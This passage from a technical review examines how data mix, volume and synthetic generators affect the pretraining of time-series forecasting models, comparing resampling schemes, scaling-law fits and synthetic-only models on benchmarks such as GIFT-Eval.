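A second experiment compared QUALS with simpler ways of balancing GIFT-Eval Pretrain. On GIFT-Eval tasks free of leakage, the small Chronos model had a MASE of 0.663 with QUALS, 0.755 after balancing by domain, 0.757 by dataset and 0.793 by catch22 features. The catch22 version followed BLAST's procedure with different statistics, but did worse than balancing by dataset. Balancing a corpus by statistical pattern therefore does not always help, and the choice of statistics matters. Shao and colleagues had warned against using statistics tied directly to predictability, because equal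 sampling could then bring in harmful examples. This may explain the catch22 result, but neither paper tests it.

Synthetic data may explain part of the gap. QUALS includes synthetic series, while the description of the shared pool mentions only GIFT-Eval Pretrain. On ARIES, a benchmark made of synthetic series, the three simpler methods had MSEs between 0.73 and 0.80, and QUALS had 0.34. We would expect a difference that large if the simpler methods had trained without synthetic data. The same experiment also lists BLAST as an alternative, but the BLAST scores match those of models trained on BLAST's own collection of 321 billion observations, so that comparison is not controlled either.

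In the main result, the base TimeMoE trained with QUALS reached an average MSE of 0.315 on the five benchmarks after only 26.2 billion tokens, compared with 0.333 for BLAST and 0.350 for the original. This comparison has the same weakness, because the three models trained on different raw data.

### The accuracy law

Another way to choose sampling weights is to estimate difficulty from the series itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, cut a series into *N* windows, each covering the history and the future of one forecast. For each window they compute the amplitude spectrum *A*ᵢ, which lists how strong each cycle length is. The complexity of the series is the variance of these spectra around their average:

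$$C(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert A_i - \bar{A}\rVert^2$$

A series that repeats the same cycle has nearly identical spectra and a complexity close to zero. Wang and colleagues then trained five kinds of forecasting network on each of 940 series from LOTSA, 4,700 models in all, and kept the lowest error for each series. Up to a complexity of 309, these errors roughly followed

$$\text{MSE} \approx e^{0.0054\,C} - 1$$

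The correlation between complexity and log(MSE + 1) was about 0.8. A complexity of 100 corresponds to an MSE of about 0.72, and a complexity of 200 to about 1.94.

They call this relation the accuracy law and use it to judge whether a benchmark has room for improvement. Every series in ETTh2 and ETTm2 had a lower error than the formula predicts, so they consider both datasets saturated. But the formula is a curve fitted through scattered points, many of which lie below it, so it gives the typical error for a series of that complexity rather than the lowest error possible.

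Wang and colleagues retrained two forecasting models, TimeMoE and Sundial, on a trillion-point corpus called TimeBench. They changed only the sampling weights, to favour complex series. Both models improved on 100,000 newly generated series, by what Wang and colleagues call "a large margin". They show the gains in a chart but give no figures in the text.

This experiment controls the raw data well but cannot separate diversity from difficulty. Complexity is high when the windows of a series differ from one another, which makes the series both more varied and harder to forecast. Random noise also produces spectra that differ from window to window. The choice of test data may also explain the result, because Wang and colleagues generated series that differ strongly from existing corpora by a version of the same measure, and training on complex series may have been better preparation for them.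 A test on simpler series would show whether the new weights make those forecasts worse.

### Hard patterns and unpredictable windows

QUALS and the accuracy law experiment both favour difficult data, but removing the most difficult data can also help. Li, Song and Wang (2026), in *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models*, used an existing forecaster to score every window by its error. Within each dataset they dropped the easiest 10% and the hardest 10%, so that every dataset kept its share of the corpus. They trained each network for the same number of steps on all the windows, on a random 80% and on the middle 80%. The MASE on GIFT-Eval was:

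| Model | All windows | Random 80% | Middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.777 |
| Moirai | 1.017 | 1.022 | 1.005 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.804 |

Training on the middle 80% of windows by difficulty lowered the error by 1% to 2% compared with training on all of them. Each dataset's share of the data stayed the same, so the gain comes from selecting windows by difficulty, not from a change in the balance between datasets. With only the middle 40% or 60%, no model had a lower MASE than with the full data.

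In a separate test with TimesFM on ETT and Weather, keeping only the easiest or only the hardest windows was worse than choosing at random. The easiest 40% gave an average MSE of 0.287 and the hardest 40% gave 0.289, compared with 0.279 for a random 40% and 0.276 for the middle.

Li, Song and Wang also ranked the windows across the whole corpus instead of within each dataset, which can remove most of a dataset whose windows are unusually easy or hard. The model did worse with this ranking at both sizes they tested, 40% and 80%. Because the amount of data and the rule for difficulty were the same under both rankings, this is fairly direct evidence that coverage of the sources matters.

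*Kairos* (2025) trains a forecasting model by sampling predictable data more often, the opposite of what QUALS does. The model had a MASE of 0.738 with this rule and 0.748 without it, an improvement of about 1%. Removing any one of three parts of the architecture raised the MASE more, to between 0.753 and 0.767.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods measure difficulty differently. QUALS measures how slowly a model improves on a bin of thousands of stretches. A bin where progress is slow can contain overlapping cycles that recur often enough for the model to learn them eventually. Li, Song and Wang score single windows, and the hardest windows often contain a sudden jump that nothing in the history predicts. A model could therefore benefit from more training on complicated patterns and less on unpredictable events. QUALS could still mistakenly give extra weight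 to a bin that is mostly noise, since the loss there would also fall slowly.

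## Scaling curves: what more data buys

The experiments in the previous section kept the raw data the same and changed the mix. Researchers who study scaling instead train the same network on larger and larger corpora, try to keep the mix constant, and plot the error against the amount of data. For language models, these curves have been regular enough to predict the gain from a larger corpus.

The strongest case for volume in forecasting is based on a scaling curve. According to *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, doubling the corpus lowers the zero-shot percentage error by about 10%. At that rate, going from 10 million to 1 billion time points halves the error, with each domain's share of the data held roughly constant. Balanced sampling in BLAST lowered error by 9%, about as much as one doubling, though on a different error measure.

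### Reading a scaling law

A data scaling law usually has the form

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\,b}}$$

where *L* is the error of a model trained on *D* time points. *E* is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The other term is the part that more data can remove. *B* sets its size and the exponent *b* sets how fast it shrinks, since doubling *D* multiplies it by 2⁻ᵇ.

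Suppose *E* is 0.20, the exponent *b* is 0.1 and the removable part is 0.30 at 1 billion time points, for a total error of 0.50. Doubling the data multiplies the removable part by 0.933, which lowers it to 0.28 and cuts the total error by 4%, to 0.48. Halving the removable part takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. If *b* were 0.5, it would take four times as much.

If the floor is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −*b*. Many researchers fit such a line without checking for a floor, which makes the exponent look smaller if there is one. In the example, the slope at 1 billion time points is −0.1 × 0.30/0.50 = −0.06. This makes exponents from different papers hard to compare. A line without a floor also predicts that the error will eventually approach zero, which is impossible when the data are noisy.

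### Two ways to enlarge a corpus

The formula includes the number of time points but not their sources. A researcher can vary the amount of training data by drawing random subsets of a whole corpus, which keeps each dataset's share about the same, or by adding one dataset after another, which changes volume and diversity together.

The two-level model from the section on learning theory shows how much this choice can matter. With a variance of 1 between domains and 4 between examples, and a start of ten domains with ten examples each, the variance of the estimate is:

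| Total examples | More examples from the same 10 domains | More domains, 10 examples from each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1400 | 0.1400 |
| 1,000 | 0.1040 | 0.0140 |
| 10,000 | 0.1004 | 0.0014 |

Both columns follow a scaling law with an exponent of 1. The floor is 0.1 and *B* is 4 with the same ten domains, while new domains give no floor and a *B* of 14. More data from the same ten domains stops helping near the floor, but data from new domains continues to reduce the error. A researcher who saw only the middle column might wrongly conclude that no further data would help. The floor of a scaling curve can therefore include error that a more varied corpus would remove.

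Synthetic data make it harder to separate diversity from volume. In *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Lan, Le and colleagues (2026) train a model to flag unusual stretches in series it has never seen. They use synthetic series because real anomalies are rare and seldom labelled. Their generator combines a trend, a seasonal pattern and noise, drawing new waveforms, frequencies and phases for each series, and then inserts anomalies of more than 20 types. Running it for twice as long gives twice as many parameter settings but no new type of anomaly, so, as with the generator behind *EIDOS*, whether diversity has grown depends on how one measures it.

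### Cutting a corpus down

Rasul and colleagues plotted an early scaling curve for time series with Lag-Llama, keeping the corpus fixed. The curve shows the model's loss against its training budget, measured in epochs of 100 randomly drawn windows. In 1,000 epochs, training draws 100,000 windows from a corpus of 352 million time points, so most of them are new to the model, but they all come from the same 20 datasets. The validation windows come from those datasets too, so the loss measures in-domain performance.

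Rasul and colleagues proposed using the curve to predict performance with larger corpora. Their fitted formula gives a loss of −0.78 after 100 epochs and −0.86 after 1,000, with a floor of −6.12. The loss can fall below zero because it is the negative logarithm of a probability density. A floor so far below the rest of the curve is mostly a product of the formula, so it is weak evidence of what more data would achieve.

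In *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024) assembled a corpus of about 8 billion time points from 38 sources, including building energy use (31%), audio recordings of speech and birds (24%), climate (19%) and traffic (18%). The effective number of its six data groups is 4.4, so the corpus is better balanced than LOTSA. They trained a transformer with about 20 million parameters on fractions of the corpus and tested it on held-out series from the same sources.

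To keep the mix of datasets constant, they shortened every long series to the same fraction of its length. At one tenth, a traffic record of 175,296 readings shrank to about 17,530. A year of daily sea temperatures would shrink to 36 readings, too few for a model that takes 256 as input, so they instead kept the whole series with a probability of one tenth. Each dataset's expected share of the corpus therefore stayed the same at every corpus size.

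The error fell along a power law over four orders of magnitude of data:

| Measure | Fitted exponent | Change when the data double |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.062 | −4.2% |
| CRPS | 0.027 | −1.9% |
| Negative log-likelihood, plus 2 | 0.188 | −12.2% |

These fits set no lower limit on the loss. The last row also depends on an arbitrary constant, because Edwards and colleagues added 2 to the negative log-likelihood to keep it positive, and they note that such a constant can change the slope. The gains are steady but small on the more familiar measures. If the MSE line held over the whole range, 10,000 times as much data would lower MSE by about 44%.

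Edwards and colleagues also shrank the corpus in ways that did not preserve its diversity, and these "failed to reveal any clear scaling behaviour". They give no figures for this result, which is often used as evidence for diversity. A simpler explanation is that the test set always covered all the sources. If a cut removes the audio recordings, the model is tested on audio without having trained on any, and its error jumps for a reason unrelated to the number of time points. The curve would therefore be irregular if it matters which datasets are missing. That irregularity does not show whether a more varied corpus helps with sources that no version of the corpus contains.

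Even their careful method cannot keep diversity fixed at the smallest sizes. One ten-thousandth of the corpus is about 800,000 time points. M4 Hourly, one of the datasets in the corpus, has 414 series of about 900 readings each. At that size, the program keeps each of these series with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the chance that even one is kept is about 4%. Many of the smaller datasets must therefore be missing from the smallest subsets, although their expected shares are unchanged.

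The length of training probably varied as well. A full run of 100,000 steps processes about 13 billion time points, which is less than two passes through the whole corpus but some 16,000 passes through the smallest subset. Edwards and colleagues stopped training early to avoid overfitting, so models with little data would usually have trained for less time. This is a sensible way to get the best model from each subset, but the resulting curve combines the effects of more distinct data and longer useful training.

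Their test is also in-domain, and it measures only how well the model predicts the next reading. In three examples, longer forecasts improved as the model grew and its next-step loss fell, but Edwards and colleagues did not fit a scaling law for longer forecasts or unfamiliar sources.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

*Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* fills part of this gap with separate curves for in-domain and zero-shot data. Its corpus contains 16.8 billion time points filtered from LOTSA. The filter removes series with missing values or too much noise, thins repetitive data and reduces climate data from nearly 90% of the archive to 28% of the corpus. Transport and energy each make up another 28%. The in-domain test uses a held-out 5% of each subset, and the main zero-shot test uses ETT, Electricity and Weather.

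The 10% gain per doubling of data is a fall in zero-shot mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the actual value. In-domain MAPE falls by only about 3% per doubling. The corresponding exponents are about 0.15 for zero-shot data and 0.04 for in-domain data. Extra data therefore seems to help most on data unlike the training set, which is where a foundation model needs it.

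Measured by negative log-likelihood, extra data helps more in-domain than zero-shot, the opposite of the ranking under MAPE. MAPE can be misleading when actual values are close to zero. A forecast that is off by 2 has an error of 200% if the actual value is 1, but only about 2% if it is 101. A few series with small values can therefore dominate the average, and much of the zero-shot gain could come from avoiding a few very large percentage errors. Both measures improve with more data, but only MAPE supports the claim that unfamiliar data benefit more from volume.

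The zero-shot scaling curve also differed on a second collection of test datasets, from the Monash archive. The paper attributes this to how the unseen data relates to the pretraining data. A single exponent for "zero-shot performance" would hide this dependence on the type of test data.

These subsets keep the same mix of domains, but the larger ones contain more distinct series. Almost all the energy data, for example, come from Buildings900K, which has about 539,000 series of roughly 8,760 readings each. If the subsets keep series whole, the 10-million-point subset would include about 320 buildings and the 1-billion-point subset about 32,000. Some of the apparent benefit of volume could come from this wider variety of buildings. Varying the length of the records from the same 320 buildings would measure the effect of volume more directly.

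### When the model is too small

Model capacity is a third variable. Capacity means how many different patterns a network can represent, and researchers usually approximate it by the number of parameters, *P*. In language modelling, a common scaling law includes it as a separate term:

$$L(P, D) = E + \frac{A}{P^{\,a}} + \frac{B}{D^{\,b}}$$

A small model has a higher error floor because its capacity term is larger and more data does not reduce it. Suppose that *E* is 0.20, the data term is 0.10, and the capacity term is 0.20 for a small model and 0.05 for a large one. If extra data halves the data term, the small model's error falls from 0.50 to 0.45, or 10%, and the large model's falls from 0.35 to 0.30, or 14%. Testing only the small model would therefore underestimate the proportional benefit of more data for the large one.

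*Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* found that a transformer needed at least 3 million parameters to beat exponential smoothing, a classical method, on unfamiliar data, even when trained on the full corpus. The paper also estimates that the corpus should grow in proportion to *P*⁰·⁸, where *P* is the number of parameters, so a model twice as large needs about 1.7 times as much data.

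It also concludes that a larger model helps more than a larger corpus, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 0.8 for the ratio of the parameter exponent to the data exponent. A ratio below 1 means the data exponent is larger, so doubling the data should lower the error more than doubling the parameters. Edwards and colleagues found that which one helps more depends on the error measure. Their exponents for MSE are 0.062 for data and 0.042 for parameters, while those for CRPS are 0.027 for data and 0.036 for parameters.

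More pretraining data can even make forecasts worse. In *Olivia*, Fei, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting model with 5.1 million parameters that transforms every series into a shared set of coordinates before processing it, to make series from different domains more alike. They pretrained the main version on only 67 million time points from 11 datasets. When they varied the amount of pretraining data, zero-shot error on Weather and Traffic first fell, then gradually rose as the corpus grew.

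Fei and colleagues suggest that the error rises because larger time series corpora contain more conflicting patterns and a model this small may be unable to absorb them all. Both causes are plausible, but limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because in the formula above, more data with a fixed *P* can only lower the predicted error or leave it almost flat. For the error to rise, the added data must change what the network learns, for example by making it give up accuracy on some patterns to fit others.

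The type of data is another possible explanation. About 72% of the 67 million time points come from temperature and rainfall records and from road sensors, which resemble the Weather and Traffic test sets. If the best-performing corpus in the scaling test had a similar mix, adding other kinds of data would have diluted the most useful data. Fei and colleagues do not specify whether their larger corpora contained new datasets or more data from the same ones, so volume, diversity and type may all have changed.

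Fei and colleagues also varied the model's depth. Going from two layers to four lowered the error on Electricity and Traffic, but adding more layers raised it slightly. Capacity could still be the limit, because a deeper network may need more data before it helps, and they did not test the deeper models on the larger corpora. Training a small and a large model on both a small and a large corpus with the same mix would give a clearer answer. If the small model gets worse with more data and the large one improves, capacity is the likely cause. If both get worse, the mix is the more likely cause.

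### Comparing released models

Another way to look for an effect of volume is to compare models that already exist. Fei and colleagues list the corpus sizes of several models and test them zero-shot with the same input of 512 readings. Averaging their MSE scores over ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm2 and Weather gives:

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining time points | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivia | 5.1 million | 67 million | 0.319 |
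| SEMPO | 6.5 million | 83 million | 0.322 |
| ROSE | 7.4 million | 0.89 billion | 0.328 |
| Timer | 67 million | 28 billion | 0.352 |
| Chronos, small | 46 million | 84 billion | 0.391 |
| TimeMoE, base | 113 million | 309 billion | 0.457 |
| Sundial | 128 million | 1,032 billion | 0.372 |

The test conditions, more than the corpora, probably explain why more data appears to make forecasts worse in the table. Olivia has the lowest error with less than a four-thousandth of TimeMoE's data, but TimeMoE accepts up to 4,096 past readings, so an input of 512 may put it at a disadvantage. In the comparison that accompanied the QUALS corpus, the original TimeMoE had an average MSE of 0.350 on Weather and all four ETT datasets. A change in the test conditions can evidently shift a model's error by more than most of the gaps in the table.

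The table shows that a model can score well on these few benchmarks without training on a large corpus. Because the table compares finished models, it cannot show how more data would affect any of them.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, made a much more systematic comparison. They tested 21 released models on 23 forecasting tasks from six domains, with many combinations of input length and forecast horizon. Their error measure *R* is the model's MASE divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast. With *P* in millions of parameters, *K* past readings as input and *H* steps to forecast, their fitted law is approximately

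$$\log R = 0.966 + 0.043\log H - 0.362\log K - 0.0018\,\log P\,\log K + 0.022\,(\log K)^2$$

The law describes how error depends on a trained model's size and the length of the history a user supplies. It has no term for training data, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a larger corpus. Because the law includes the product of log *P* and log *K*, larger models gain more from a long history. With 2,048 past readings, doubling the parameters lowers the error by about 1%. For a model with 100 million parameters, extending the history from 1,024 to 4,096 readings lowers the error by about 4%.

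The effects of history length and parameter count can therefore both be mistaken for an effect of data volume. Conversely, when larger models are also trained on larger corpora, gains from the data may be wrongly attributed to the parameters if the scaling law has no data term.

The five Toto 2.0 models, which range from about 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, reduce this problem because they have the same architecture and, presumably, much the same training data. Dai and colleagues removed all five, refitted the law to the other 16 models and predicted how Toto's error would change with size. Averaged over forecast horizons, the predictions were off by 1.1% with 2,048 past readings and 1.5% with 4,096. This is good evidence that capacity helps across different designs.

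The effect of capacity is modest, though. Across Toto's model sizes, which span a factor of about 600, the law predicts that error falls by roughly 9% when the input is 2,048 past readings. The law's own predictions are typically off by 10% on the results used to fit it and by 13% on separate public results. The differences the law doesn't explain, including any effect of the training data, are therefore about as large as the benefit of 600 times as many parameters.

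## Models trained on generated series

Scaling curves for real data can extend only as far as the available archives allow, but a program that generates series has no such limit. *Chronicle* (2026), which presents a model for both text and time series, describes a generator that makes a series of about 32,000 readings in 1 to 3 milliseconds, so 10 million series would take about three to eight hours.

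If the same network forecasts real series well after training on one generator's output and badly after training on the same amount of another's, the difference must come from how varied the generated series are or how closely they resemble real ones. If volume alone were enough, almost any generator would work, provided it ran for long enough.

### KernelSynth

Two widely used methods come from *Chronos* (2024), the paper that introduced Amazon's forecasting model of that name. KernelSynth draws series from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. Each process has a covariance function, or kernel, which specifies how strongly the values at any two times, *t* and *t*′, vary together. The procedure has three steps:

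1. A program draws a random number of kernels from a bank. Linear kernels produce trends, periodic kernels produce seasonal cycles, and radial basis function kernels produce smooth local variation.
2. It joins them into one kernel, choosing at random whether to add or multiply.
3. It evaluates this kernel at every pair of time steps and draws one series with that covariance and a mean of zero.

As a small example, take the linear kernel *tt*′, which describes a straight line with a random slope, and a periodic kernel *κ*, which describes a random pattern *s*ₜ that repeats. Adding the kernels gives the sum of the two curves. Multiplying them gives the pattern multiplied by time, because

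$$\text{Cov}(t\,s_t,\; t' s_{t'}) = t\,t'\,\kappa(t,t')$$

Suppose the random draws give a slope of 0.5 and a two-step pattern of 1 and −1:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Pattern | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Kernels added | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Kernels multiplied | 1 | −2 | 3 | −4 | 5 | −6 |

Adding a linear kernel to a periodic one produces a cycle on a rising line, and multiplying them produces a cycle whose swings grow. A few basic kernels can yield many kinds of series, but the curves are mostly smooth and rarely contain sudden jumps or isolated spikes.

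KernelSynth is also slow, because the computation needed to generate a series grows with the cube of its length. *TempoPFN* (Moroshan, Siems and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.32 series per second at a length of 2,048 readings, on a server with 128 processor threads. Ten million series would take almost a year at that rate. Only simpler generators can produce large volumes of data with very little compute.

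### TSMixup

TSMixup is the technique that BLAST adapted to average real series with random weights. The original version draws up to three series straight from the training datasets, without grouping them by pattern first, and rescales each one before averaging. Suppose it draws a traffic series and a river series, divides each by its mean, and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
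|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 200 | 600 | 200 | 600 |
| Traffic, rescaled | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| River | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| River, rescaled | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Blend | 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 1.45 |

A blend of traffic counts and river flow keeps the rhythm of the traffic and the upward drift of the river. Without rescaling, the traffic counts would dominate the blend. *Moirai 2.0* made 30 million blends of up to four series each, with 63 billion observations in total.

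The Chronos team trained the same 46-million-parameter model with and without TSMixup, which blends training series. Blending made little difference to in-domain forecasts but improved zero-shot forecasts, as one would expect if it adds variety. The improvement is less likely to come from repeating less data, because training used only about 51 million windows and the 84 billion real observations would fill about 146 million without overlap. Short series could still have repeated, however.

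Across training mixes with 0% to 100% KernelSynth series, performance was best at around 10% and tended to get worse beyond that. Because the length of training stayed the same, each synthetic series replaced a blend of real ones. The synthetic series seem to have supplied missing patterns in small amounts but displaced more useful data in large amounts. The model trained only on KernelSynth performed worst of the set but still beat several of the baselines.

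### The 2024 case for real data

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Foundation Time Series Model*, compared training on generated series with training on real ones. Their generator drew a random cycle of 8 to 199 steps, repeated it and usually added a trend. They trained a small transformer on 500,000 such series, and three other networks on real series from the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, using one subset at a time. All the models forecast six steps ahead on datasets outside their training data.

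Kuvshinova and colleagues concluded that even a limited number of real series is better than flexible synthetic ones. Their M4 results support this. The hourly subset has only 414 series, yet networks trained on it had the lowest MAE on seven of eight test datasets. Across the six M4 subsets, training on real data gave the lowest MAE on five to seven of the eight.

The results for M3 were mostly the opposite. Networks trained on its monthly subset won on 8 of 14 test datasets, but those trained on the quarterly subset won on only one, and those trained on the other two subsets won on none. The quarterly subset has 756 series, more than M4's hourly subset, so the number of real series does not explain the difference, and the choice of series mattered more.

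The comparison also changed the network along with the data. It set three networks trained on real data, including one built on a language model, against two trained only on synthetic data, the team's own transformer and the earlier ForecastPFN. Comparing the best result from each group favours real data, because that group had more networks. The generator was also simple, and Kuvshinova and colleagues noted that judging synthetic data would require testing more sophisticated ones.

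### What synthetic-only models achieve now

Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, tried to close the gap that Kuvshinova and colleagues had reported. Their generator, SarSim0, starts from SARIMA, a classical family of models in which each reading is a weighted sum of earlier readings and random shocks. Some weights make a series grow out of control. A weight of 1.1 on the previous reading, for instance, multiplies an initial value almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps, so SarSim0 samples only weights that keep the series stable. It then combines a fast seasonal series with a slow one, such as a daily rhythm inside a weekly one, and adds bursts of noise that depend on the level of the series. Oreshkin and colleagues generated about a billion series during training.

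TempoPFN uses a recurrent network with 40 million parameters, trained on about 10 million series from a mixture of generators. TabPFN-TS takes a less direct route. Its network trained on synthetic tables, and a program converts each forecasting problem into a table for it. The scores below are from GIFT-Eval, relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which scores 1:

| Model | Training data | CRPS | MASE |
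|---|---|---|---|
| TempoPFN | Synthetic only | 0.533 | 0.788 |
| TabPFN-TS | Synthetic only | 0.544 | 0.771 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | Includes real | 0.550 | 0.758 |
| YingLong, 50 million parameters | Includes real | 0.567 | 0.822 |
| PatchTST with SarSim0 | Synthetic only | 0.573 | 0.837 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | Includes real | 0.574 | 0.808 |
| Moirai, large | Includes real | 0.599 | 0.874 |
| Chronos, base | Includes real | 0.647 | 0.870 |

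Synthetic-only models have therefore caught up with the real-data models of 2024 on this benchmark. They still trail the best recent models on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. Moroshan and colleagues list skill scores, which measure the reduction in MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast, of 35.5% for Chronos-2, 30.2% for TimesFM 2.5, 27.6% for TabPFN-TS and 25.7% for TempoPFN. TempoPFN ranks fifth by the share of comparisons it wins but eighth by skill score.

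Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from its use of related series, which TempoPFN does not use. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronos-2* that this adds 4.1 percentage points to the model's skill score. Without it, the model would still score about 31%, well ahead of both synthetic-only models.

These models differ in design as well as data. An earlier report, *Chronos-2* (2025), allows a closer comparison because it trained one version of its model on synthetic series alone. On GIFT-Eval and a second benchmark of 27 datasets, this version did only slightly worse than the one also trained on real data. *FlowState* lists it among the leading zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval.

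Oreshkin and colleagues trained the small Chronos network on SarSim0, whereas the original had trained mostly on real data. The new network had a better CRPS on GIFT-Eval (0.608 against 0.662). On the M-Series, a collection of over 100,000 mainly business and economic series, its CRPS was slightly better (0.100 against 0.103) and its MASE slightly worse (0.896 against 0.882). Their version also trained for more steps and produced each forecast in one pass, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

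These results overturn the general conclusion of the 2024 study. A good generator can provide most of the benefit of real data, and a model trained on its output can beat models trained on billions of real observations. Real data still seem to help, since the full Chronos-2 slightly outperforms its synthetic-only version. The 2024 study's other finding, that the choice of real data source strongly affects the result, still holds.

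Synthetic pretraining also works for classification, which assigns a series to a category, such as a type of heartbeat. *The impact of data set similarity and diversity on transfer learning success* (Ehrig, Sonnleitner and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which Rotem and colleagues pretrained a network on 15 million synthetic series. After further training on only 10% of the target dataset's training data, this network classified better than one pretrained on a real dataset from the same archive.

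CauKer, a newer generator, creates random networks of cause and effect in which each variable is a curve. *TimEE* (2026) explains that the resulting series form clusters, which makes them suitable for training models to tell series apart. Preparing a model to classify a new dataset without further training is harder, because the generator must produce whole labelled tasks as well as varied series.

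### More kinds of series or more series

Oreshkin and colleagues trained the same networks on three generators. The results for PatchTST, a transformer, are typical:

| Generator | Number of series | CRPS, GIFT-Eval | CRPS, M-Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSynth | 10 million | 0.702 | 0.119 |
| ForecastPFN | About 1 billion | 1.060 | 0.105 |
| SarSim0 | About 1 billion | 0.573 | 0.097 |

ForecastPFN's generator multiplies a trend, a seasonal pattern and noise. The model trained on its series had a 51% higher error on GIFT-Eval than the KernelSynth model, and did worse than repeating the last cycle, despite training on roughly a hundred times as many series. That estimate assumes ForecastPFN used the same volume as SarSim0, because the training settings were identical. The extra volume did not make up for a poor match between the generator and the test data.

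On the M-Series, however, ForecastPFN's generator did better than KernelSynth. Many of these series are short and regular, with clear trends and seasons, like those ForecastPFN's generator produces. The ranking of generators therefore depends on the target data, as the ranking of the two TOTEM specialists did.

Removing parts of SarSim0 tests variety more directly, because the program keeps generating new series and the volume stays the same. Removing the step that combines two seasonal series raised PatchTST's CRPS on GIFT-Eval from 0.576 to 0.647, or 12%, and removing the noise raised it by 3%. On the M-Series, removing the noise lowered the error in the shorter training runs, so extra variety did not help every target.

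Moroshan and colleagues tested a wider range of generators, training TempoPFN on each of eleven alone and on the full mixture with one removed at a time. Every run lasted 500,000 iterations. The model trained on the full mixture had a CRPS of 0.577 on GIFT-Eval.

| Generator | Used alone | Removed from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CauKer | 0.600 | 0.656 |
| Gaussian processes, wider set of kernels | 0.632 | 0.591 |
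| KernelSynth | 0.638 | 0.611 |
| ForecastPFN | 0.715 | 0.617 |
| Stochastic differential equations | 0.815 | 0.729 |
| Sine waves | 0.868 | 0.628 |
| Random rhythms | 0.953 | 0.642 |
| Sawtooth waves | 1.187 | 0.628 |
| Spikes | 1.215 | 0.645 |
| Anomalies | 1.310 | 0.630 |
| Steps | 2.199 | 0.640 |

The mixture beat every generator used alone, and removing any one of them raised the error. Even the step generator, useless on its own, helped when combined with others. The generator based on stochastic differential equations was the most valuable addition. In its series, random shocks push the value away from a typical level, a steady pull brings it back, and both that level and the volatility can switch abruptly.

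But the number of types does not explain the scores. Without that generator, the remaining ten gave a CRPS of 0.729, worse than CauKer, KernelSynth or ForecastPFN alone, although the mixture contained all three. This may be because spikes, steps and other narrow patterns then took up too much of the training. As in the resampling experiments, the balance between patterns may matter as much as their number.

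Augmentation also makes the comparison with single generators uncertain. Moroshan and colleagues augmented the generated series with random changes, such as reversing them or blending several together, but they mention this only for the full mixture. Without augmentation, the full mixture had a CRPS of 0.610, slightly worse than CauKer alone. If the single-generator runs did not use it, the mixture's advantage could come from augmentation.

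These runs also did not keep the number of distinct series fixed. Each generator supplied between 500,000 and 2 million series, compared with 10 million for the mixture, so the single-generator models probably repeated their data more often. Extending training on the mixture to 3 million iterations also lowered the CRPS by 8%, from 0.577 to 0.533. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of generator types and the number of series separately, with several training runs for each combination, much as Lai and colleagues did for chaotic systems at a single volume.

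The network mattered much less than the generators. When Moroshan and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter transformer on the same mixture, its CRPS was 0.581, less than 1% worse than TempoPFN's.

### Broad coverage or built-in knowledge

Models trained only on synthetic series might succeed because their generators cover so many patterns that almost any real series resembles some of them. Alternatively, the designers may have used their knowledge of the target data to decide what to generate. The generator would then be an indirect way of supplying suitable training data, and its success would be weaker evidence that diversity drives generalisation.

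Designers build some knowledge of real-world series into their generators. TempoPFN's generators use periods such as 7, 30 and 365.25 steps, and its augmentations include weekend dips and month-end spikes. SarSim0 combines two seasonal cycles because traffic, web use and electricity demand have them, and removing this step hurt performance most.

Moroshan and colleagues took TempoPFN's range of forecast lengths from the GIFT-Eval benchmark and based its patterns of missing readings on the benchmark's statistics. They also used GIFT-Eval to measure the value of each generator. If they used those scores to decide which generators to keep, the mixture could suit the benchmark without containing any of its series.

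TempoPFN's errors reflect what its generators produce. It does well on series with sudden bursts, which several generators imitate, and poorly on series with several overlapping seasonal cycles. On one long-range electricity task its CRPS was 1.010, compared with 0.656 for TiRex, a model trained partly on real data. Moroshan and colleagues take this weakness as evidence that they did not tune the generators to the benchmark's seasonal patterns. That is a reasonable reading, but the weakness also means that a large mixture of generators does not cover every common pattern by chance.

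Other results support broad coverage. CauKer's random networks don't imitate data from any particular field, yet the model trained on them alone came within 4% of the one trained on the full mixture. Oreshkin and colleagues tested their models on four simulated physical and biological systems, very different from the business series they had in mind, and found errors comparable to those of models trained on real data.

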